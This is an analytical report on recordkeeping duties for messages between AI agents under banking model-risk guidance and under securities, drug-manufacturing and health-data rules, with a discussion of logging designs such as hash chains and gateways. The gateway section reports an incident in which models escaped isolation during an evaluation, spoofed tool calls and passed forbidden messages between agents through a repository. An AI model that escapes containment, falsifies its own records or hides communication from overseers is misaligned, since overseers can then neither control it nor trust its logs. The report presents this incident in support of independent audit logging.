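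Under the guidance, records of a model's development and validation had to be detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement that people be able to understand the records. But the guidance's requirement applied to the description of the model, not to a log of what the model did in each case. A bank could meet it with a clear manual for its four agents and keep none of the messages about a particular applicant.

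Several other passages came closer to the exchanges between agents:

- **Downstream effects.** Banks were to test how a model's results affected other models that used those results as inputs.
- **Inventory.** The guidance considered it useful to list each model's inputs, outputs and underlying components, which could include other models.
- **Changes to code.** Banks were to log all changes to a model's code so that someone could audit them.
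- **Overrides.** When staff ignored or altered a model's output, the bank was to document and analyse the reasons. A high rate of overrides often meant that the model needed revision.

The passage on overrides is the most relevant to agent records, because a bank cannot analyse overrides without records of individual cases. It was written with human experts in mind, such as a loan officer who approves an application despite a low score. In a multi-agent system, one agent may similarly ignore or alter another's output. A bank that extended the idea to agents would want to know how often the orchestrator left out a remark from the document reader, and whether the omission was justified. It would therefore need to record both the remark and the summary that omitted it.

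However, the definition of a model fit agents poorly. Sharma (2026), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals in February, questioned whether a definition built around relatively static models could cover dynamic, increasingly autonomous systems. Seven weeks later, the agencies replaced the guidance and excluded such systems from the new version.

### What changed in April 2026

The new text, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, is shorter and less prescriptive. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

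| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate", with no test of how much detail is enough |
| Inventory | Useful to list inputs, outputs and component models | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Links between models | Part of aggregate risk, and testing should cover effects on other models | Part of aggregate risk |
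| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | Not expressly excluded | Excluded, unless statistical, economic or financial theories underlie the rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance has only two sentences on documentation. According to them, documentation can support continuity, help a bank track recommendations and exceptions, and make a faulty model easier to fix. The earlier requirement that an outsider be able to understand the model is gone. Elsewhere, the guidance describes documenting a model's design and main assumptions as part of validation, so banks still have reason to record them.

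The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote that describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves controls for them to the bank's own risk management and governance practices. A similar footnote in the 2011 guidance called for a "rigorous control process" for qualitative methods outside its definition of a model. The 2026 footnote leaves more to the bank, and neither footnote mentions logs.

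OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, rescinded older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It also announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. The guidance's exclusion of agents is therefore better viewed as a postponement than as a judgement that they need no controls.

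### If "interactions and dependencies" covered agents

Under the 2026 guidance, it is sound practice to assess risk across all of a bank's models as well as for each one. This aggregate risk reflects "interactions and dependencies among models" and their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. The wording is almost the same as in the 2011 guidance. The 2026 guidance does not apply to agents, but a bank could choose to follow this practice when designing its own controls for them.

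For the loan application, it would draw attention to important dependencies, such as the policy checker's reliance on the case file and the scoring agent's reliance on the orchestrator's summary. If the agents all run on the same language model, a vendor update could change how each of them handles an unusual payslip on the same day. Testing each agent separately could miss all of these dependencies, because the document reader and the policy checker would each pass their own tests.

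A bank could learn a lot about these dependencies without keeping its customers' messages. The 2011 guidance recommended sensitivity analysis, which means making small changes to a model's inputs and checking how its outputs change. It also suggested changing several inputs together, which can reveal unexpected interactions. For example, the bank could run 500 invented applications through its agents with and without a note about unpaid leave. If the note never changed a decision, the bank would know before launch that the system either lost such notes or had no way to use them. It would then have to read some of the test messages to find out which.

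This would justify detailed logs during testing, and probably samples of messages from live use, where documents are messier than in a test. It is a much weaker reason to keep every message about every applicant. The passage concerns the bank's combined risk from all its models, and the 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. One mistaken refusal has very little financial effect on the bank, however much it harms the applicant.

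On the other hand, a bank that followed the passage would have to look for weak handoffs in advance. A provider might satisfy Article 12 by comparing inputs with outcomes, without ever examining the messages in between.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. Citing an executive order published in October, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that American law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term does not refer to AI that surpasses humans. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers other models.

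The OCC's framework creates no new duties, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves. Still, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider, so a bank's lawyers will presumably read it.

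The framework groups its sixteen components into six "pillars". Documentation and auditability is in the Assurance pillar, along with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. According to the OCC, this pillar is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. For the lender, such evidence might show that the policy checker ran on every application and that nobody had changed the 35% limit. It would not show that the remark about unpaid leave was missing unless the bank had made the handoff a control, for example by requiring the orchestrator to pass on anything the document reader marked as unusual.

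Other components bear more directly on the channels between agents. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document "who or what" can invoke an agent, which would include another agent. The bank could consider explainability and interdependencies when it assesses the risk of a use. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and may include observing the system in real time. Plans for failures may also cover outside agents that deal with the bank through its own channels, such as the applicant's assistant.

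Under the data governance component, a bank may consider the quality, origin, access and retention of new data that an AI system creates, including prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs. Because it mentions embeddings, this component covers some of the material that agents exchange in latent communication as well as their text. But it suggests managing these records as data, without favouring records that people can read. The privacy component includes data minimisation and deletion, so it could lead a bank to keep less of this data.

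The OCC also suggests that a bank classify risk by the consequences of failure and how much agency it has handed over, not by technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. On this approach, the lender's policy checker would deserve close attention because its comparison of two percentages decides the application. The April guidance, however, excludes the same comparison as simple arithmetic.

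### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. Its federal financial regulator, OSFI, published Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. In July 2026, Friesen reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that institutions had less than a year to become able to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A bank that can't explain how information moves between its agents would find this difficult. However, the guideline's definition of a model refers to input data, processing and results, not to exchanges between agents. The guideline is not legislation, but OSFI expects institutions to follow it and supervises them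 accordingly.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It predates the spread of agents and was not written for their messages, but its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it is easier to apply to a language model that writes a summary. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that are not models. Like the Canadian guideline, it sets expectations rather than legal requirements.

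Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is the only one of these three texts written specifically for agents, and it discusses multi-agent systems. It is also the least binding, as it is voluntary, applies to all industries, and comes from the country's technology regulator, not its bank supervisor.

Of these texts, the ones that discuss agents most have the least legal force. The binding record-keeping rules for financial firms are in a separate body of law and do not depend on whether a program counts as a model.

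### One model, four models or none

Suppose the lender were an American bank with more than $30 billion in assets, and its scoring agent were a language model that calls a conventional scorecard, a statistical formula that estimates the chance of default. The two versions of the guidance would apply roughly as follows.

| Part of the system | 2011 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Probably not a model, because it produces text | Excluded as agentic AI |
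| Document reader | Doubtful, because it copies a figure instead of estimating one | Excluded as agentic AI |
| Scorecard | A model | A model |
| Language model that calls the scorecard | Arguably part of the scorecard's input and reporting components | Excluded as agentic AI |
| Policy checker, as a fixed rule | Doubtful | Excluded as simple arithmetic |
| All four agents together | Arguably one model with three components | Excluded as agentic AI |

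Under the 2026 guidance, none of the four agents is a model, but the scoring agent contains one, the scorecard. The bank would validate the scorecard, monitor it and list it in its inventory. The scorecard is the only part of the system that the guidance covers, and it played no role in the mistake.

The 2011 definition could have covered the whole system as a single model, even though its final output is a refusal and not a number. The document reader would supply the data, the scorecard would process it, and the other agents would turn the result into a decision. The 2011 text called for validating all of a model's components, so the bank would then have had to examine the document reader and the orchestrator too.

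It is easiest to count four models under the Canadian and British definitions, which don't require a model's output to be a number. Even under those definitions, the policy checker might count only as a rule that deserves similar controls. The question mostly doesn't arise under the OCC's framework, which classifies risk by use case. Lending would be one use case, and its risk classification would depend on what the agents can do to an applicant and how closely a person supervises them.

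Whether the four agents count as one model or several affects which records a bank needs. If they are one model, the bank can validate them largely through outcomes analysis, which compares decisions with how the loans later performed. This works poorly for refusals because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the orchestrator is a model of its own, its output is the summary at step 4. A validator would have to compare a sample of summaries with the remarks the orchestrator received, and would probably find that the orchestrator tends to leave out facts such as unpaid leave.

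A credit officer could make that comparison if the agents exchanged text messages. If they exchanged key-value caches, the validator would need one of the decoding tools that lose exact figures, or would have to judge the orchestrator by its effects on later decisions. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept indirect methods for the models their guidance covers, suggesting that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory. A bank that applied the same approach to its agents could defend an unreadable channel to an examiner if it had tested the results thoroughly, but it would find any single refusal harder to explain.

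## What sector audit rules require of messages between agents

Bank guidance largely lets banks decide which agent records to keep. Several other industries have binding recordkeeping rules, and firms that keep too few records can face penalties. Regulators designed these rules around people and conventional software, and each recordkeeping duty applies under its own conditions. Under these rules, firms must record a message between two agents only if it meets the conditions for one of those duties.

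| Rule | Who must keep the record | Trigger | How long | Form for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | US securities brokers and dealers | A communication about the firm's business | Three years | Legible copies and a human-readable download |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/590 | Investment firms | A transaction | Five years | Machine-readable XML |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/580 | Operators of trading venues | An order | Five years | Standard fields and codes |
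| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Firms with electronic records that US drug and device rules require | An operator's entry or action that changes a record | As long as the record itself | Open to review and copying |
| 45 CFR 164.312(b) | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Activity in a system with patient data | Not stated | Not stated |

Suppose a securities firm with offices in New York and Frankfurt trades its own money through three agents. One proposes what to buy, one decides how much, and one sends the order to an exchange. The proposing agent recommends putting 0.4% of the firm's €25 million portfolio into a turbine maker, which is 4,000 shares at €25 each. The sizing agent misreads the figure as 4% and tells the execution agent to buy 40,000.

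### Whether agents send and receive communications

eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives the text of Rule 17a-4 in force in July 2026. Paragraph (b)(4) covers "all communications received" and "all communications sent" by the firm, "including inter-office memoranda and communications", if they relate to "its business as such". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, first issued the rule in 1948.

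The proposing agent's message is about buying securities, which is a dealer's core business. The paragraph includes inter-office communications, so a message doesn't have to leave the firm to be covered. It also doesn't limit senders and recipients to people, and its definition of communications includes sales scripts, which are not messages from one person to another.

The opposing argument is that the rules cover only messages that the firm itself sends and receives. When two employees exchange a memo, the firm acts through both of them, but an agent is arguably just the firm's software. Dealers' programs have long passed quantities and prices to one another, and the industry does not seem to treat those transfers as memoranda. On this view, the recommendation of 0.4% is a step in a calculation, even though it is written in English.

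The SEC's test doesn't settle whether a firm must keep these messages. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a July 2026 law firm note, cites a 2001 SEC release under which that depends on a message's content and audience, not its medium. The content here favours keeping the message, but the audience is another program, and the SEC wrote the test to treat email like paper at a time when every audience was human.

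FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has a narrower rule. The supplementary material to its Rule 3110 requires firms to retain the "internal communications and correspondence of associated persons", and its by-laws limit "associated persons" to natural persons. Rule 3110 therefore does not cover an AI agent's internal communications. But a firm cannot rely on this exclusion alone, because FINRA Rule 4511 also requires it to keep whatever the SEC's rules require.

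The case for keeping the record is much stronger if the execution agent negotiates a price with another dealer's agent, because the firm has then exchanged messages with an outsider, even though no person wrote or read them.

### How chat apps became business records

According to Sidley, the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition. This vagueness has let regulators extend the rule from paper to email and then to chat apps without amending the text. From 2022, the SEC and FINRA penalised firms whose staff had discussed business on platforms that the firms did not archive. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the industry's main lobby group, counts over 90 SEC cases and more than $2.2 billion in penalties. Sidley puts the two regulators' combined penalties at over $1.1 billion.

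SIFMA complains that the SEC applied strict liability and gave no credit for good-faith efforts to prevent use of unapproved apps. It also cites two SEC commissioners who objected that the cases revealed no violations beyond record-keeping. If regulators treated agent messages the same way, the trading firm could face a penalty for deleting the 0.4% message even if the sizing agent had read it correctly.

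But extending the rule to agents would be a bigger step. The chat-app cases involved employees, so regulators only had to decide that the medium didn't matter. With agents, they would also have to decide that the rule applies without a human sender and reader. The chat-app cases are still a reason for caution, because a firm can't recover messages it deleted before a regulator announced its interpretation.

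Recordkeeping gaps can also occur in approved channels. *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks*, published by Global Relay, a company that sells archiving, reports that FINRA found firms failing to retain non-email messages sent through channels the firms had approved. In a multi-agent system, a shared memory not connected to the archive would be a similar gap.

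### What FINRA and the SEC have said about agents

FINRA has commented on agents several times but has not created a duty to record their messages. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and it mentions storing prompt and output logs "for accountability and troubleshooting". In the trading firm, such logs would capture most of the messages between agents, because one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's prompt.

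The better reading of that suggestion is that it creates no new record-keeping duty, though some commentators have treated it as one. Archive Intel, another archiving vendor, points out that FINRA included it among practices a firm "may want to consider" when governing its own AI systems. The company takes this position even though it would presumably sell more archiving if the duty existed. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA executive Ruppert on the kinds of agents firms are exploring, also states that it creates no new requirements or interpretations.

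FINRA published its report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms now tell FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA's report warns of agents' "limited auditability" and suggests detailed activity logs. It also suggests giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A firm that followed this suggestion would have no agents that execute trades, although Ruppert's list in January included such agents.

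The SEC has been less specific. Almazora's *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026) lists "super intelligence threats" among the subjects SEC examiners will scrutinise. The phrase probably means threats from AI, since the OCC uses "super intelligence" that way. According to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers thought that neither regulator had set AI-specific retention rules and that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

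The rule may soon change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" criterion. Sidley expects the SEC to narrow the duties, since the agency's agenda labels both proposals deregulatory. Neither seems to have appeared by early December.

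### The dispute over AI outputs as records

Lawyers who advise securities firms differ on how far the current rules reach. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's books-and-records obligations change materially once an AI system can act rather than only generate content. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) predicts that firms that already "treat AI logs as records" will be best prepared for future regulation. This is advice about prudence and does not imply that the current rules require those logs.

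In *AI compliance*, a podcast by Reed Smith lawyers with a guest from the archiving vendor Smarsh, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) think that whether an AI output is a record depends on its use. An output that is evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. They see a fairly clear case for retaining what a chatbot says to customers. They consider retention "a much harder argument" for agents that work inside the firm, and suspect that most firms accept the risk of not capturing those exchanges.

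They also point out that firms normally keep only the final version of a document, but must keep communications on a subject even if they are not final. In the turbine trade, if the proposing agent's message is a draft of the order, the firm can delete it once the order is finished. If the message is a communication, the firm must keep it alongside the order, and an investigator can see that the recommendation was for 0.4%.

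SIFMA wants the SEC to exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools, arguing that they are not communications between natural persons, or between the firm and natural-person customers or other outside parties. The draft rule attached to its letter would exclude them by covering only messages between registered staff and certain natural persons, or messages within the firm to several registered staff. Read literally, the draft would also exclude a chatbot's messages to customers, which Diana and colleagues consider the messages that most clearly should be kept.

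The best argument for SIFMA's position is that agents can produce far more text than employees, and most of it will never interest an investigator. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) claims that the existing rules already cause "massive over-retention", although its evidence comes from small, informal industry surveys. SIFMA adds that firms would still have to supervise communications and could keep more than the minimum.

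But agents may take over discussions that employees used to have in writing. If an analyst emails two registered traders to recommend buying turbine shares for resale to customers, the firm must keep the email for three years, and SIFMA's draft would not change that. If agents replaced the analyst and the traders, the draft would let the firm delete the same recommendation immediately. Automating the work would therefore remove the record of how the firm reached its decision.

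### Legible copies

If a message between agents counts as a communication, the trading firm must store it in an electronic system that either keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change or uses a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. The system must be able to download the record in both "a human readable format" and a reasonably usable electronic one. The firm must also give the SEC "legible, true, complete, and current copies" on request.

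These are the most explicit readability requirements among the five rules. Text messages meet them easily, but they would be awkward for a firm whose agents exchanged key-value caches. The firm could print the numbers legibly, and that might be enough. The rule also requires "easily readable" images for microfilm, so "legible" may refer to the quality of the copy rather than whether anyone understands it. Similarly, a firm that received a letter in Finnish would presumably comply by producing it in Finnish.

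However, the rule lists the human-readable format separately from the electronic one, and the distinction would mean little if machine data satisfied both. Giving the SEC a description written by another model wouldn't solve the problem, because a description that gets figures wrong is not a "true" copy. A firm that thought its agents' messages might be communications would take a considerable risk by sending them in latent form.

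An outside vendor that stores a firm's required records on its servers generally has to file an undertaking with the SEC not to obstruct access to them. SIFMA reports that some cloud providers refuse to file one. A firm whose agents run on a vendor's servers would therefore be wise to keep its own copy of the agents' messages.

### A code for the responsible algorithm

The Frankfurt office must report its trades to the financial supervisor by the end of the next working day. Under Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the report must identify the "person or computer algorithm" within the firm that made the investment decision. Article 9 requires the same for execution. Delegated Regulation 2017/580 requires trading venues to keep matching codes with each order. EU law expressly allows for software to be responsible for a decision, whereas the American rule does not mention algorithms.

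The firm assigns each algorithm a code, which must be unique for each "set of code or trading strategy" and stay the same over time. For the turbine trade, the firm reports the execution agent's code as the execution code because that agent chose the exchange and split the order into eight parts of 5,000 shares.

The investment decision is harder to assign. Article 8 refers to a decision to acquire or dispose of "a specific financial instrument", and the proposing agent chose the instrument. But the sizing agent set the purchase at ten times the amount the proposing agent had recommended. When several people or algorithms contribute to an execution, Article 9 lets the firm name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. Article 8 has a similar provision for investment decisions taken by several people but does not mention several algorithms. The firm could reasonably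 apply the same approach to the two agents, or treat them as a single strategy with a single code.

None of these choices would reveal the mistake. The reports would show purchases of 40,000 shares in total, the price and two codes, and every field would be accurate. If the firm had named the proposing agent, the supervisor would have the code of the only agent that got the amount right. If the firm had used a single code for both agents, the supervisor could not tell them apart. The regulations have no field for what one agent told another, so the firm could comply fully without keeping the message.

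The code might not reflect a change of model either. If a vendor updated the language model behind the sizing agent, the agent could behave differently while the firm's own code and strategy stayed the same. The wording is unclear on whether the firm would then need a new designation.

Trading firms faced a version of this problem before language models, because one program often chose the trade and another routed the order. The EU responded by requiring firms to identify the program responsible for each function. In 2016, FINRA extended its registration requirement to the people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms. Both measures help supervisors identify the programs or people involved, but neither requires firms to keep the messages between programs.

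A separate EU duty, in the MiFID II directive, is closer to the American rule. It requires investment firms to record electronic communications relating to trades on their own account, which raises the same question of whether software can communicate. Financial firms also keep their AI Act logs among such records.

The EU amended the parent regulation for trade reports in 2024, and its securities authority, ESMA, then consulted on revising both delegated regulations. The algorithm codes seem to be unchanged so far. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* mentions a newer ESMA plan to merge three reporting regimes, from which critics expect little benefit. If the merger includes trade reports, ESMA could use it to let firms name more than one algorithm for a decision.

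### Operators of drug and device records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug and device makers to keep many records, such as the results of tests on each batch of a drug. Part 11 of its regulations applies when those records are electronic. Paragraph 11.10(e) requires audit trails that independently record the date and time of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". Changes to a record must not obscure its earlier contents.

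Part 11 does not define "operator". Other paragraphs limit access to authorised individuals and require every electronic signature to belong to one individual, which suggests that the FDA had people in mind. But if an agent's changes were not operator actions, a firm could avoid the audit trail by having agents edit its records. A firm could instead treat the employee who started the agent as the operator and the agent as that employee's tool. A careful firm would record both the employee and the agent, since the employee may not know what the agent changed.

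Passing a message to another agent does not usually create, modify or delete a required record. When the FDA issued the rule in 1997, it explained that turning off an alarm belongs in the audit trail but that switching between screens need not be recorded. Most messages between agents are closer to switching screens. The audit trail would start when an agent acted on a message and altered a record.

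The rules that require the underlying records may cover more than the audit trail rules do. Suppose one agent reads a drug's strength from a laboratory instrument as 94%, just below the lower limit of 95%, and puts the figure in shared memory. A second agent dismisses it as an outlier, orders another test, gets 97% and enters that in the batch record. The audit trail for the batch record would show only the 97%. But the FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity treats all data that a firm generates to satisfy the agency's manufacturing rules as records from the moment they are generated. The 94% would therefore be a record even though it never left the agents' shared memory.

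Those manufacturing rules also require a written investigation when a batch fails to meet its specification. The second agent's reason for dismissing the result would be important evidence for that investigation. Of the five rules, this is the clearest case in which an exchange between agents could contain something a firm has to keep. The duty arises from the content of the exchange, regardless of who took part.

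Part 11 also requires firms to be able to produce copies of their records "in both human readable and electronic form". But since 2003, the FDA has stated in guidance that it does not generally intend to enforce Part 11's specific provisions on audit trails and copies, although firms must still comply with the underlying rules. Those rules also determine how long firms must keep the audit trail. For many drug production records, the minimum is one year after the batch's expiry date.

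### Activity in systems with patient data

The security rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, have the broadest trigger for logging. Under 45 CFR 164.312(b), healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors need mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use" electronic patient data. The duty does not depend on a sender, a decision-maker or an operator. HIPAA's definition of an information system includes software and communications, so a hospital's triage agent passing a patient's blood results to a scheduling agent is almost certainly activity in such a system.

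However, the rule does not specify what a log entry must contain. The hospital could record that the triage agent sent one patient's results to the scheduling agent at 09:14 without recording the content of the message. That entry would help the hospital detect an agent that opened files it had no reason to, but not find out why the scheduling agent gave an urgent patient a late appointment.

Enforcement has focused on access. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a case in which someone had used a former employee's login for a year to access the records of about 80,000 patients. Regulators faulted the group for failing to review its records of system activity. They were concerned with who had opened the files, which a list of agents and access times would show without the text of any messages.

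HIPAA also gives the hospital reasons not to log the text. A log that repeats a patient's results becomes another store of patient data, and the hospital must protect it and limit its use. Switching to latent communication might not avoid this, because a cache could still count as patient data if someone could recover the results from it, even though no employee could read it.

The audit-control rule sets no retention period and does not require readable logs. HIPAA requires firms to keep certain documentation for six years, including records of actions that the security rules require them to document, and many organisations keep their logs that long to be safe. The audit-control rule requires a hospital to "examine" activity as well as record it, so its staff or their tools must be able to interpret the entries, but the entries can describe a message without reproducing it. In January 2025,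 the US health department proposed more detailed security duties.

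## How firms interpret the duties and build their logs

A firm has to decide during development what its agents will log, but European firms still lack a finished standard that defines which events to log. In the meantime, vendors, industry bodies and legal writers have published their own interpretations. On a narrow reading, a firm logs what enters or leaves its system: inputs, outputs and tool calls. On a broad reading, it also logs every handoff between agents, often in a form that reveals later tampering.

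### Logging at the edge

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, takes the narrow view. Its advice on the AI Act gives the example of an agent that reads a customer's request and issues a refund. AAIF argues that the important event in an agentic system is often an action rather than an answer, so it recommends that developers record each tool request and its result, along with the versions of the model and policy in force at the time, and protect those records from later changes. It does not list messages between agents among the records to keep.

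This works for the refund, because the payment is a tool call, but less well for the refused loan. An edge log would hold the payslips, the credit bureau's response and the refusal, and probably the income of €2,060, since the document reader saves it to the case file. An investigator could compare that figure with the payslips, but would find neither the remark about unpaid leave nor the summary that omitted it.

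How much an edge log captures also depends on how the agents are connected in code. The document reader's remark would belong in the log as a tool result if the orchestrator called the reader as a tool, but it would leave no entry if both agents ran in one program and passed text through an ordinary function. A firm that adopts the narrow reading should decide which exchanges matter before its developers choose between these designs.

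Diana and colleagues suspect that most American securities firms don't record what their internal agents exchange. If they are right, these firms may have informally reached a similar position.

### Logging every handoff

The data company Redpanda starts with a case much like the lender's, in which an agent denies a credit application, the applicant complains, and a regulator wants to know why. According to Redpanda's *AI agent audit trails*, published on 1 December 2026, the firm should be able to produce every input that shaped the decision, every model call and its output in sequence, every tool call with its parameters, the chain of delegation, and any human approval. Like the prompt logs FINRA mentions, this log would contain nearly all the handoffs.

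Redpanda sells gateways that capture such records, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. Article 12 requires logging only of events relevant to its three purposes. A regulator may well ask the questions Redpanda lists, but the power to ask them doesn't oblige a firm to have logged the answers.

Nannini and colleagues base their broad reading of the duties on the Act's rules on modification. They are concerned about drift, where an agent's behaviour changes after launch, for instance because it has accumulated memories. A provider that didn't plan for such a change may have substantially modified its system without noticing. According to a summary by Smith, a co-author, they argue that a provider that can't replay a chain of actions, or detect drift against a baseline, can't demonstrate that its system is still the one it assessed. They want providers to keep versions of an agent's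 tools and memory so that someone can replay them.

Mahale, by contrast, found no provision that requires records good enough for a rerun. The argument from drift is persuasive for an agent that rewrites its own memory between customers. It is weaker for the lender's agents if they start fresh with each application, because a log of changes to their models and instructions would then record most of the ways they could drift.

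Some advocates of broad logs make more modest legal claims. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose that firms log agents' sessions in full, including prompts, written reasoning, replies and tool results. Both work for JFrog, which sells a registry that could store these logs. But they note that the Act does not define a format for an agent session, and they warn that adopting their scheme does not certify compliance.

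### Records that reveal tampering

Other vendors argue that Article 12 implicitly requires tamper-evident logs. In Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the developer of a signing tool called Asqav concedes that the article doesn't say "tamper-proof", but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it without detection. Vaara's developer claims in *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* that the Act requires records a stranger can verify. This post appeared on a European Commission community site but does not represent the Commission's view. Both developers promote tools that would meet the requirement they describe, although Vaara's developer publishes its format and checking program openly.

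The technique behind most of these tools is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th log entry, H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the resulting fingerprint. Suppose the lender has one entry for each of the seven steps, and an employee later edits the fourth so that the orchestrator's summary appears to mention the unpaid leave. The fourth fingerprint no longer matches its entry, and recalculating it changes the fifth, sixth and seventh. Anyone who kept the original *h*₇ could prove that the log had changed.

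However, if nobody outside the lender has *h*₇, the employee can recalculate the last four fingerprints and leave a chain that looks intact. Asqav's developer proposes signing every entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold. That stops the agent from rewriting its history, but it doesn't stop a lender that holds the key from doing so. To convince a suspicious regulator, the lender would have to deposit its fingerprints with an outsider or let someone else sign the entries.

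Logs need a separate defence against deletion. Vaara numbers its signed receipts and marks the last one, so if receipts 0 and 2 survive, its checker reports that receipt 1 is missing. This works only for events that were given a number.

A sealed log can still be incomplete or wrong. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true or that it covers every relevant event. If the lender never logged step 3, its chain would still verify but wouldn't help anyone find the remark. Asqav's developer therefore goes too far in asserting that any implementation of these principles "will satisfy what Article 12 is getting at", because Article 12 concerns which events a system can record, and a firm can seal a log of the wrong events.

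### Gateways and trace identifiers

Firms usually capture agents' traffic with a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the tools or models they call. The gateway writes its own log, so the record doesn't depend on an agent's account of what it did, which may be false. Kainan and Hershman describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal security evaluation. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

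A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it can miss messages that agents exchange by other means. In the same incident, about 1,200 agents used an internal software repository, not a messaging system, to exchange messages they were not supposed to share. The lender's gateway would miss step 2 if the document reader wrote directly to the case file.

To link separate log entries into a trace, agents pass two identifiers with each request. When the loan application arrives, the orchestrator creates an identifier for the whole trace and sends it to the document reader, along with a second identifier for its own current step. The document reader keeps the first and replaces the second with one for its own step before it calls anything else. Software can later assemble the entries into a tree that shows which step called which. Each entry is a *span*, which records the start,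 end and parent of one operation.

AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents*, a guide to an open-source agent framework, warns that without shared identifiers, developers have to match logs from different services by hand. If the lender's vendor kept the identifier it received, that identifier would serve as the join key Mahale wants for traces spread over several firms. A draft from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on shared computing infrastructure, would also pass on the identity of the user who delegated authority to the agent, which would help to establish who authorised an action as well as which agent took it.

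### What the common tools record by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its conventions for AI give every logging tool the same names for the same facts. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for an agent's name, version and conversation identifier when these are available. The text of messages and the agent's instructions are "Opt-In". A firm that follows the conventions without opting in will know that one agent called another, but not what it sent. The conventions were still in development in April 2026, so these details may change.

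The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its maintainers deprecated its logging feature in July 2026. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the feature will work for at least another year, but new software shouldn't adopt it. The protocol has no built-in replacement, according to a page on MCP for Python developers. The maintainers recommend using OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output instead.

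The same release made gateways easier to build, because every web request must now carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. The header is reliable because servers reject requests whose header and body don't match, according to the notes on the Model Context Protocol's release candidate. But a gateway that logs only headers would record that the scoring agent called the credit bureau, not that the bureau reported repayments of €520 a month.

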